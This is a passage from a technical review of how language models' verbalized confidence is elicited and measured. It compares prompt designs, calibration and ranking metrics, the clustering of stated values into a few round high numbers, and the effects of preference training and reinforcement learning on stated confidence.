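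Wording affected the models' confidence more than correctness did. On average, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. On TriviaQA, wrong answers received slightly more confidence on average when the correct answer appeared in its alternative form. The models could still lower their confidence, giving an average of 0.183 to answers taken from unrelated questions.

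Kim and Kang found that when a model had answered wrongly, its confidence in its own answer was 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer, and about the same as in the correct answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn than in the same answer from the user. This effect can't explain Kim and Kang's result, because all the answers they supplied appeared in the model's turn.

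Verbalized confidence still had an AUROC of 0.702 in the main experiment. The two findings are compatible because this AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that uses only the difficulty of each question, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. A confidence measure can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be poor at choosing between two answers to the same question.

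### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turn their findings into a checklist. A study should report:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer, and confirmation that the score and the label both refer to that answer
- the full text before the scored answer, including the chat template, and the point where the answer starts
- how it combines token probabilities, how it marks answers, and whether they are letters or free text
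- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE, with the ECE estimator and its bins
- paired intervals for the difference between channels
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model

A review of twelve published comparisons covered fifteen token-probability methods. The papers stated the scoring context explicitly for eleven of the methods and linked code for seven. Because the review was targeted, it shows that practice varies but not how often papers across the field omit these details.

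Every context affects the probabilities read in it, so the context should be chosen to suit how the probabilities will be used. If a system scores its own answer before deciding whether to show it, Kim and Kang recommend reading the probability in the prompt that produced the answer. A system that checks answers from another source needs a threshold set on answers from that source.

Their evidence is limited to short English answers marked by string matching, mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used one main confidence prompt, plus a variant with a scale from 0 to 100. They tested no closed models, long answers or conversations, and no model reasoned before it answered.

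## Experiments that change how verbalized confidence is requested

Kim and Kang varied the text before an answer but kept nearly the same request for a probability. Other researchers have varied the request itself. The main designs come from Tian and colleagues, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), and *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025).

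| Design | Sample wording | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and number together | "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct" | Tian and colleagues |
| Number in a second turn | After the model has answered: "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" | Tian and colleagues |
| Several guesses | "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct" | Tian and colleagues |
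| Reasoning about confidence first | "Then, reason about the confidence in your answer" | Wang and colleagues |
| Whole answer space | A probability for every candidate answer; the numbers "must sum to 1" | Wang and colleagues |
| Answer as if from someone else | In a new chat: "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" | Xiong and colleagues |

A new prompt can lower ECE without making confidence more informative. It may lower all the confidence scores, or it may improve the model's answers, so that the same inflated scores are closer to its accuracy. We need accuracy and a ranking metric alongside ECE to tell these cases apart.

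### Several guesses and second turns

On SciQ, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.234 when Tian and colleagues asked for one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. They scored only the guess to which the model gave the highest probability. Selective accuracy rose only from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four. ECE also changed much more than selective accuracy for the other models. Each cell in the table below gives the value for one guess, then for four.

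| Model | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: selective accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.744 → 0.763 | 0.389 → 0.203 | 0.545 → 0.455 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.843 → 0.815 | 0.350 → 0.198 | 0.622 → 0.619 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.663 → 0.667 | 0.440 → 0.372 | 0.411 → 0.377 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.776 → 0.711 | 0.345 → 0.274 | 0.573 → 0.473 |
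| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.648 → 0.648 | 0.386 → 0.231 | 0.502 → 0.465 |

ECE fell in all ten cases, but selective accuracy rose in only two and fell in seven. Selective accuracy depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well confidence ranks them, so some of those falls may come from worse answers. The results tables don't give accuracy for each prompt, so they can't confirm this. Either way, the extra guesses mostly changed how high the stated confidence was.

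Temperature scaling can improve calibration by much of the same amount as asking for several guesses. Fitting a single temperature on 20% of the questions lowered ChatGPT's one-guess ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. With four guesses and temperature scaling, ECE was 0.051. After scaling, the Brier scores for one and four guesses were nearly equal (0.214 and 0.209).

Asking ChatGPT for its confidence in a second turn, rather than along with its answer, made its calibration worse. With one guess, ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA, from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ and from 0.389 to 0.431 on TruthfulQA, and selective accuracy fell on all three. The second-turn request had the highest ECE of any verbalized prompt in the study on every question set. With four guesses, ECE doubled on SciQ (from 0.065 to 0.130) but hardly changed on TriviaQA. The cause is unclear. The model rates its own answer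 in both versions, so that can't explain the difference. It may choose its guess differently when the same prompt also asks for a probability.

### Why listing alternatives can lower confidence

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking a model for several answers from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives to their first answer. Asking for several answers can also limit confidence arithmetically, because if only one answer can be right, the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A model that gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to three alternatives has at most 0.6 left for its top answer. If it gives only one answer, it can assign that answer any probability up to 1.

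Asking for several guesses doesn't enforce this limit, however. Wang and colleagues print one exam question with a model's replies to three prompts. When asked for one guess, the model stated a confidence of 0.98. When asked for two, it gave 0.95 to the same option and 0.35 to another, a total of 1.30. When asked for a probability for every option, with a total of 1, it gave its original choice 0.60. Much of the written reasoning in that last reply was about making nine numbers add up, and the 0.60 never changed, so a longer discussion of confidence is not necessarily more careful.

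In a design that Xiong and colleagues call multi-step, the model breaks the problem into steps and states its confidence in each, and the researchers multiply the values to get an overall confidence. Five steps at 95% each give 77%. Multiplying makes sense if every step must be right and the errors are independent, but it also lowers confidence in a solution merely because the model divided it into more steps.

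### Better answers with the same confidence

Xiong and colleagues tested five models from 2020 to 2023 and found much worse calibration than Tian and colleagues had. Their plain prompt asked for an answer and "your confidence in this answer". With this prompt, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551 across eight sets of reasoning and professional questions. GPT-4 did better, at 0.180 and 0.627.

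They then compared prompt designs on five of the question sets. The table averages their results for GPT-3.5.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.7% | 0.414 | 0.576 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then answer and confidence | 66.8% | 0.244 | 0.554 |
| Multi-step | 63.9% | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| Several guesses | 45.3% | 0.178 | 0.652 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE because it produced better answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 28% to 80.3% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. With the same prompt, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every GSM8K answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, even though its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

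By contrast, asking for several guesses gave the lowest accuracy and the best AUROC. Its ECE is less certain than the table suggests, because another table in the same paper gives much higher values on two of the five question sets. Those values would raise the average ECE to 0.246, about the same as for step-by-step reasoning. The average AUROC from that other table is 0.659, which is still the best.

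No design worked best for every model and question set. Asking for several guesses worked best overall for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 improved most consistently when it rated its answer in a new chat. The older GPT-3 improved little with any wording. Its verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54 when it gave several guesses and 0.50 when it reasoned step by step. The probabilities of the answer tokens in the same replies had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.55, so they contained some information that the verbalized confidence did not.

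Telling a model to be confident or cautious made almost no difference to its calibration. Xiong and colleagues opened the step-by-step prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". ChatGPT's ECE was 0.274 with the confident prompt and 0.281 with the cautious one.

### Seventeen prompts on the same models

The two early studies used different prompts, models and questions, any of which could have caused their disagreement. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) tested 17 prompts, including seven adapted from the two studies, on the same 11 models and ten question sets. Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt gave better calibrated numbers than Xiong and colleagues' plain prompt, particularly in large models, so the wording of the request explains part of the disagreement.

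The best prompt depended on the size of the model. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a confidence score helped most. More elaborate prompts, which included worked examples or asked for several guesses, made these models' stated confidence less reliable.

The larger models, from Qwen 1.5 32B to GPT-4o, did best with a prompt that combined a request for a probability, an instruction to consider the difficulty of the task and the limits of the model's knowledge, and five examples. Their average ECE was about 0.07.

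The examples are odd. One asks for Europe's largest silk producer and gives the answer "Environment of Italy" with 89% confidence. Another gives a plausible but wrong reason for the Moon's lack of weather, with 8% confidence. Such examples can hardly teach a model when to be confident, and may mainly lead it to use more of the scale, since their five confidence scores range from 8% to 89%. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often copied these scores, and Yang and colleagues discarded responses that repeated one of them.

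The combined prompt increased the resolution term of the Brier score only marginally on average. GPT-4o was an exception, as its confidence under this prompt differed clearly between right and wrong answers. Across models, calibration improved with size mostly because accuracy rose rather than because confidence fell.

### Reasoning over the whole answer space

Wang and colleagues asked newer models to spread probability over all the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models rated every option. On open questions, they proposed fewer than five candidates and added "None of the above" to cover all other answers. The study compared this request with prompts for one guess and two guesses. All three prompts told the model to reason before answering, so the comparison isolates the form of the request better than the earlier studies did.

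The table includes two sets of medical questions, MedQA and the harder MedXpertQA, along with MMLU-Pro and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. "All" stands for the prompt that covers the whole answer space.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE: one | ECE: two | ECE: all | AUROC: one | AUROC: two | AUROC: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 94% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.679 | 0.822 | 0.812 |
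| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 80–81% | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| GPT-4.1, MedXpertQA | 40–42% | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 71–72% | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedXpertQA | 16–17% | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.472 | 0.548 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-4B, OlympiadBench | 67–73% | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.305 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.653 |

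The GPT-4.1 results are better evidence than the 2023 results that a prompt can improve how confidence ranks answers as well as its overall level. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose by almost 0.10 at nearly constant accuracy, although asking for a second guess had already produced most of that gain. Its Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.124. Always stating the model's average accuracy would have scored about 0.16, so the new prompt moved verbalized confidence from slightly worse than that baseline to clearly better. Qwen3-4B's AUROC on the same questions barely changed, and its improvement came mostly from stating lower confidence.

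GPT-4.1 remained overconfident on MedXpertQA. Its best Brier score was 0.309, worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by always giving a confidence equal to its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that asked the model to list its uncertainties and consider other approaches. This prompt had a worse Brier score than the answer-space prompt for all four models on both sets of open questions, which supports their view that requiring the model to divide up the probability matters more than giving it detailed instructions. But the answer-space prompt used the most tokens of their three designs.

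The method failed on OlympiadBench, where ECE rose and accuracy dropped from 73% to 67%. A model solving a mathematics problem usually works toward one result and may have no plausible alternatives to compare it with, whereas rival diagnoses are much easier to list.

### Rating an answer as if someone else gave it

Xiong and colleagues based their new-chat prompt on the observation that people often spot mistakes in others' work more easily than in their own. Like the prompt for P(True), it shows the question and a possible answer without indicating that the model produced the answer.

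Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are more confident in an answer from their own turn than in the same answer from the user. They compared two closely matched prompts. In one, the answer is in the model's turn and the user then asks, "How confident are you that your answer is correct?" In the other, the user supplies both question and answer and asks about "the answer". The prompts differ in both the speaker and the word "your", so this comparison alone cannot separate their effects. It does show that part of a chat model's overconfidence depends on who appears to have answered, which a prompt can change without adding information about the question.

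Lowering a model's confidence in its own answers helps calibration if the model was overconfident. It helps identify which answers to check only if confidence drops more for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Rewording the request and changing the answer

Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence changes when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. For verbalized confidence, they worded the request in seven ways, changing the scale, replacing "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offering a list of phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". The confidence in a given answer had an average standard deviation of 0.096 across the seven wordings. The corresponding averages were 0.084 for length-normalized likelihood and 0.061 for P(True).

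The researchers tested the other two channels by rewording only the instruction to answer the question, so these figures do not show that verbalized confidence is the least steady of the three. When they applied those same rewordings to verbalized confidence, its standard deviation was 0.032, the lowest of the three. Verbalized confidence is therefore sensitive mainly to the wording of the confidence question. In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. On average GPT-4o was fairly steady, with a standard deviation of 0.055, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had one of 0.249. Switching from numbers to phrases mattered more than changing the scale or key term.

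*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also found that format had a large effect. In situations that called for uncertainty, a model could respond in words, by abstaining or with a number. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with words, 27% with abstention and 80% with numbers. The advantage of words was less clear for ChatGPT in 2023. Tian and colleagues had it choose a phrase on SciQ, then converted the phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. ECE improved from 0.234 with a number to 0.166 with a phrase, but selective accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.703.

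Steady verbalized confidence can also be a sign that the number depends little on the answer. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more the confidence scores differed between groups than within them. The average was 0.065 for verbalized confidence, 0.091 for random numbers, 0.194 for length-normalized likelihood, and 0.229 for P(True). Asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave a confidence of 0.85 or 0.95 to every sampled answer, including "Drama" and "Reggae". Kim and Kang's test with supplied answers also suggests that the answer has little effect on verbalized confidence.

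This weakness varies by model, with scores of 0.150 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.013 for OLMo 2 13B. It may also depend on the prompt, because Xia and colleagues asked for the confidence number in a separate step after the answer, as in the design that worked worst for ChatGPT. A prompt that makes the model compare several answers might do better on this test, but they did not try one.

### Which prompt gains carry over

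In tests on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, prompting a model to consider other answers has usually lowered ECE where one-guess confidence was well above accuracy. Where confidence and accuracy were already close, the results are mixed. Tian and colleagues tested five models on TriviaQA, and all had a one-guess ECE below 0.08. Asking for four guesses lowered ECE from 0.068 to 0.054 for ChatGPT but raised it from 0.024 to 0.041 for GPT-4 and from 0.049 to 0.075 for Claude 1. Wang and colleagues tested six models on MedQA. The answer-space prompt lowered ECE for the two with the highest one-guess values (0.224 and 0.099) and raised it for the four that started below 0.09, including DeepSeek-V3, where it rose from 0.029 to 0.096. We would expect this if the prompt lowers confidence whether or not the model is overconfident.

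Gains in ranking are less predictable. Asking for four guesses did not reliably improve selective accuracy in 2023, while the answer-space prompt raised AUROC on all five main question sets for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A model's size also does not determine which prompt suits it. Yang and colleagues found that elaborate requests worsened results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the newer and smaller Qwen3-4B became much better calibrated with one of the most demanding requests.

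Training can reduce a model's dependence on the prompt without removing it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions separately for each prompt, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, ECE after training was 0.174 with the one-guess prompt, 0.155 with the two-guess prompt and 0.052 with the prompt covering the whole answer space. On OlympiadBench, training on mathematics lowered ECE with the answer-space prompt from 0.305 to 0.205, slightly better than the 0.229 reached with the one-guess prompt after training.

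A developer therefore needs labelled questions from the intended task to choose a prompt for a particular model. The developer can also use these questions to fit a temperature, which adds no tokens per answer. A longer prompt is worth its additional tokens mainly if it also improves AUROC, which rescaling the numbers afterwards cannot do.

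## Counts of the numbers models state

However the request is worded, models mostly state their confidence as one of a few high, round percentages. This limits how finely answers can be sorted by confidence, and it distorts some of the scores researchers use to compare verbalized confidence with token probabilities.

Dai and Wang counted how often six models gave each value on a scale from 0 to 100, using 3,136 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies.

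| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Share of top three values | Accuracy at commonest value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% | 78% |

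The confidence value a model states most often is a weak indicator of whether an answer is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, one percentage point above its overall accuracy. For the other five models, the difference was three or four points.

Some of these figures are hard to believe. GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the GSM8K problems and Gemini 75%, although GPT-4 solved 93.6% in Xiong and colleagues' 2023 study. If the true accuracies are higher, the models are less overconfident than the table suggests. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which its own counts rule out. The counts imply that Gemini stated a confidence of 100 for about 65% of its wrong answers and for most of its right ones. Even if Gemini ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.57 overall, or 0.64 on any single question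 set.

Other researchers have confirmed this clustering with different models and tasks. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight distinct confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values accounted for 92% of Qwen's replies and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

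Small models often state confidences within a very narrow range. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies gave a confidence of 95 or higher, although most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and this weak discrimination came from the few replies below the ceiling.

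Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, possibly because the prompt, as printed, has instructions for classifying confidence in "the answer above" but none for giving an answer. The experiment therefore can't show whether categories would have spread the replies out.

### What meta-d′ measures

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and judged each scale mainly by meta-d′, a measure from psychology that addresses a weakness of AUROC. A model that finds a task easy has more evidence about which of its answers are right, so its confidence may rank them better even if it is no better at judging itself.

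The measure starts from d′, which describes how well someone tells two things apart. Suppose a model has to decide whether a word is missing from a sentence. It says "missing" for 84% of the sentences that lack a word (hits, $H$) and for 16% of the complete ones (false alarms, $F$). Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) = 1 - (-1) = 2,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the model's confidence ratings. If the ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, and the model's confidence has lost a quarter of the available sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two options each.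 Every ratio was between 0.5 and 1.

Dai and Wang's questions don't fit this design because a mathematics problem has no pair of options for the model to tell apart, so there is no separate d′ to measure. Dai and Wang instead computed both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence threshold. When both quantities come from the same table of confidence and correctness, the ratio no longer measures how efficiently a model judges itself. Cacioli (2026) removed the ratio used in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* for this reason. The ratio can also be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), storing a model's weights at a different precision completely reshuffled its ranking of four subject areas by this ratio but didn't change the ranking by AUROC.

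### Scales from 0 to 20, 60 to 100 and 3 to 38

With those reservations, Dai and Wang found the highest ratio on a scale from 0 to 20. Averaged over seven models (they added Llama-3-8B for this test), the ratio was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.77 from 0 to 10, 0.82 from 0 to 20, 0.77 from 0 to 50 and 0.76 from 0 to 100. Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, and accuracy hardly changed.

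A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100. Models already choose multiples of five for about 90% of their replies on the longer scale, so the shorter one gives them steps of about the same size as those they already use. However, the same confidence is written with a different numeral. To express 95% confidence on the shorter scale, a model has to write 19, which is not a round number. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five fell from 94.2% on the longer scale to 61.3% on the shorter one.

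How much ECE improves depends on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, switching to the 0–20 scale lowered ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern. Since there are no AUROC results for the separate scales, the evidence for 0–20 is mostly a ratio whose meaning is doubtful. The scale is easy to try, but a developer should check it on labelled questions first.

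When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence at all") to 100 (certainty), the ratio got worse for all six models, falling from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The models did not spread their replies across the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies spanned about 12 points on the full scale and only 3 on the shortened one. Starting the scale at 20 instead made little difference.

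Irregular scales test whether models choose round numbers even when the range gives them no reason to. On scales such as 0–73 and 14–86, multiples of five made up 69% to 83% of replies, although only about one integer in five is a multiple of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68%, and between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. With random sampling at temperature 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's replies on the 0–100 scale were still multiples of five.

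### Gaps between thresholds

Clustering limits selective prediction because a threshold can't separate answers with the same stated confidence. In the film review task of Merdjanovska and colleagues, rejecting 23.6% of Qwen's answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so anyone who needed 98% had to use it. Merdjanovska and colleagues also built a finer-grained score from the digits' token probabilities, which reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

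This comparison makes the finer score look better than it is. The published figures imply that the 140 answers between the two thresholds contain 7 errors. If the system rejected about 22 of those tied answers at random, it would reach 98% accuracy on average while rejecting only 26% in total. So the example shows that accepting or rejecting all tied answers together can reject more than necessary, but it gives no evidence that the finer score ranks those answers better than chance.

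### Why straight lines flatter sparse scores

When a score takes only a few distinct values, its curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected has only a few points, so the area under the curve depends on how those points are joined.

The invented channels A and B show how much this matters. Channel A gives every answer the same confidence, so a system using it can only reject answers at random. Rejecting half of them would leave accuracy at about 70%, so the correct area under the curve is 0.70. But the curve has only one real point, 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, and by convention it ends at 100% accuracy when everything is rejected. Joining these two points with a straight line gives an area of 0.85, which no system using channel A could achieve.

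Channel B has one more real point, since rejecting its 40 low-confidence answers leaves 60 that are 95% right. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy at its last real value until the next threshold:

$$0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.85.$$

Straight lines instead give $0.4 \times 0.825 + 0.6 \times 0.975 = 0.915$.

| Score | Straight lines | Steps | Tied answers rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
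| Channel A, one value | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Channel B, two values | 0.915 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

A score that assigns each answer a different random number would get about 0.70 by either method. Using straight lines therefore gives a constant score a much higher result than random numbers, though neither helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the inflation comes from the last part of the line, which rises to 100% accuracy across answers that all have the same score.

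Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same effect in real results. The table gives Qwen3-32B's averages over four classification tasks.

| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| One stated percentage | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Two guesses with percentages | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Average of four stated percentages | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
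| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Sampling consistency drops from first place to last. Four samples can produce only a few levels of agreement, so if they agree unanimously on most questions, most answers tie at the top. Token probability rises from last to third, although its score stays the same because nearly every answer has its own value.

Using steps somewhat underrates sparse scores, because a system could reject part of a tied group at random. The last column for channel B shows this effect. But four-sample consistency also ranks last by AUROC, which gives ties half credit, so the steps alone don't explain its low rank. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code of several earlier studies and found that straight lines were common. Areas from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same method.

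### Weighting the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues' finer score uses information that a stated number throws away. When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to all ten digits in the tens place and, after writing the 9, to all ten in the units place. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two digits, the expected value of the number is

$$\mathbb{E}[10D_1 + D_2] = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(D_1 = d)\,\bigl(10d + \mathbb{E}[D_2 \mid D_1 = d]\bigr).$$

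The exact sum requires the units digit's distribution after every possible tens digit, which would take a separate run of the model for each. An ordinary reply provides it only after the digit that the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore treat the two digits as independent and use that one distribution throughout:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(D_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(D_2 = d).$$

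Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the average units digit is 4.8 after a 9 but 2.5 after an 8. The shortcut gives $87 + 4.8 = 91.8$, and the exact value is 91.1. The error is at most 9 points times the total probability of the tens digits the model didn't write, so it is small when the tens digit it wrote has a high probability.

On the film reviews, this method increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630. Averaged over the four tasks, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23. The method therefore mainly gives a wider choice of thresholds and improves ranking little. It adds no model calls, but it requires token probabilities and assumes that each digit is a separate token. The formula also does not cover 100, the value Gemini 3.1 Pro states most often.

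### Why the numbers are round and high

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often particular number tokens appear in training text. They examined the five most likely tokens at the position where two open models write their confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability. This is weak evidence about the cause. A model at temperature 0 writes its most likely token, so the probabilities were bound to resemble the counts of stated numbers. The results on irregular scales are better evidence of a tendency that doesn't depend on the range.

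Models' habit of stating high, round numbers may come from people, who write "95% sure" far more often than "93% sure". *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists number frequency, rounding conventions and the splitting of numerals into tokens as reasons to study scales, but cautions that matching numbers in the output do not reveal the process behind them. Training models on text with different number frequencies would test the explanation directly, but neither Dai and Wang nor Merdjanovska and colleagues did this. Frequency also explains why the numbers are round better than why they are high, since 10 and 50 are round too.

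Preference training is a plausible cause of the high confidence numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models, which score replies during RLHF, two copies of the same reply, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was one that people had rejected. Two open models also gave more varied confidence scores before preference training than after it, when most scores were near the top of the scale.

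These two findings are less directly linked than they seem. In Leng and colleagues' training runs, standard RLHF worsened the calibration of stated confidence scores even though the training prompts never asked for scores. The replies contained no scores, so the reward model can hardly have favoured high ones. It may have rewarded a confident tone that carried over to the scores, but the experiment doesn't test this.

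Further training does not easily stop a model from stating the same few high confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had the same high values as right ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but the model still stated only a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

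Their explanation is that this kind of training learns only from values the model actually tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the raw score that determines $\pi_i$. Take a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, and suppose it states 0.95 with probability 0.999 and 0.40 with probability 0.001. The value 0.40 is ideal and would earn about 0.30 more than average, but the signal in its favour is only 0.0003.

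Wang and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on replies with confidence values spread evenly over the scale. After the same reinforcement learning, average ECE on eight mathematics sets was 0.086 with this fine-tuning and 0.145 without it, and AUROC was 0.863 and 0.824. Reinforcement learning alone had raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824, so the concentration of stated values slows learning but doesn't block it. With the added fine-tuning, a scale in increments of 0.05 gave almost the same AUROC as one in increments of 0.01 (0.861 against 0.863).

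A model's stated confidence can also become more informative even if it is nearly always one of two values. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to a question were right. Before training, the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence at the ceiling, and its AUROC was 0.554. On 1,000 new questions, the trained model gave 494 answers a confidence of 5%, of which 22.3% were right, and 498 a confidence of 95%, of which 77.1% were right. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. This was a second attempt. The planned version had failed because almost all its training examples had high confidence.

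## Studies of repeated sampling and of P(True)

Unlike token probability, sampling consistency and P(True) do not depend on how the model words an answer. Neither is reliably calibrated, and results vary with temperature, the examples in the prompt and how developers tuned the model.

### Sampling, grouping and counting

Sampling consistency measures confidence as the share of sampled answers in the largest matching group, so if six of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.6. Grouping is simple when the answers are numbers or option letters, because a program can extract and compare them. For free text, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a test that groups two answers only if each implies the other. The test attaches the question to both answers, since "Paris" alone doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France. A language model much smaller than the one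 answering then checks the implication in each direction. The method compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so grouping takes little computation compared with generating the answers.

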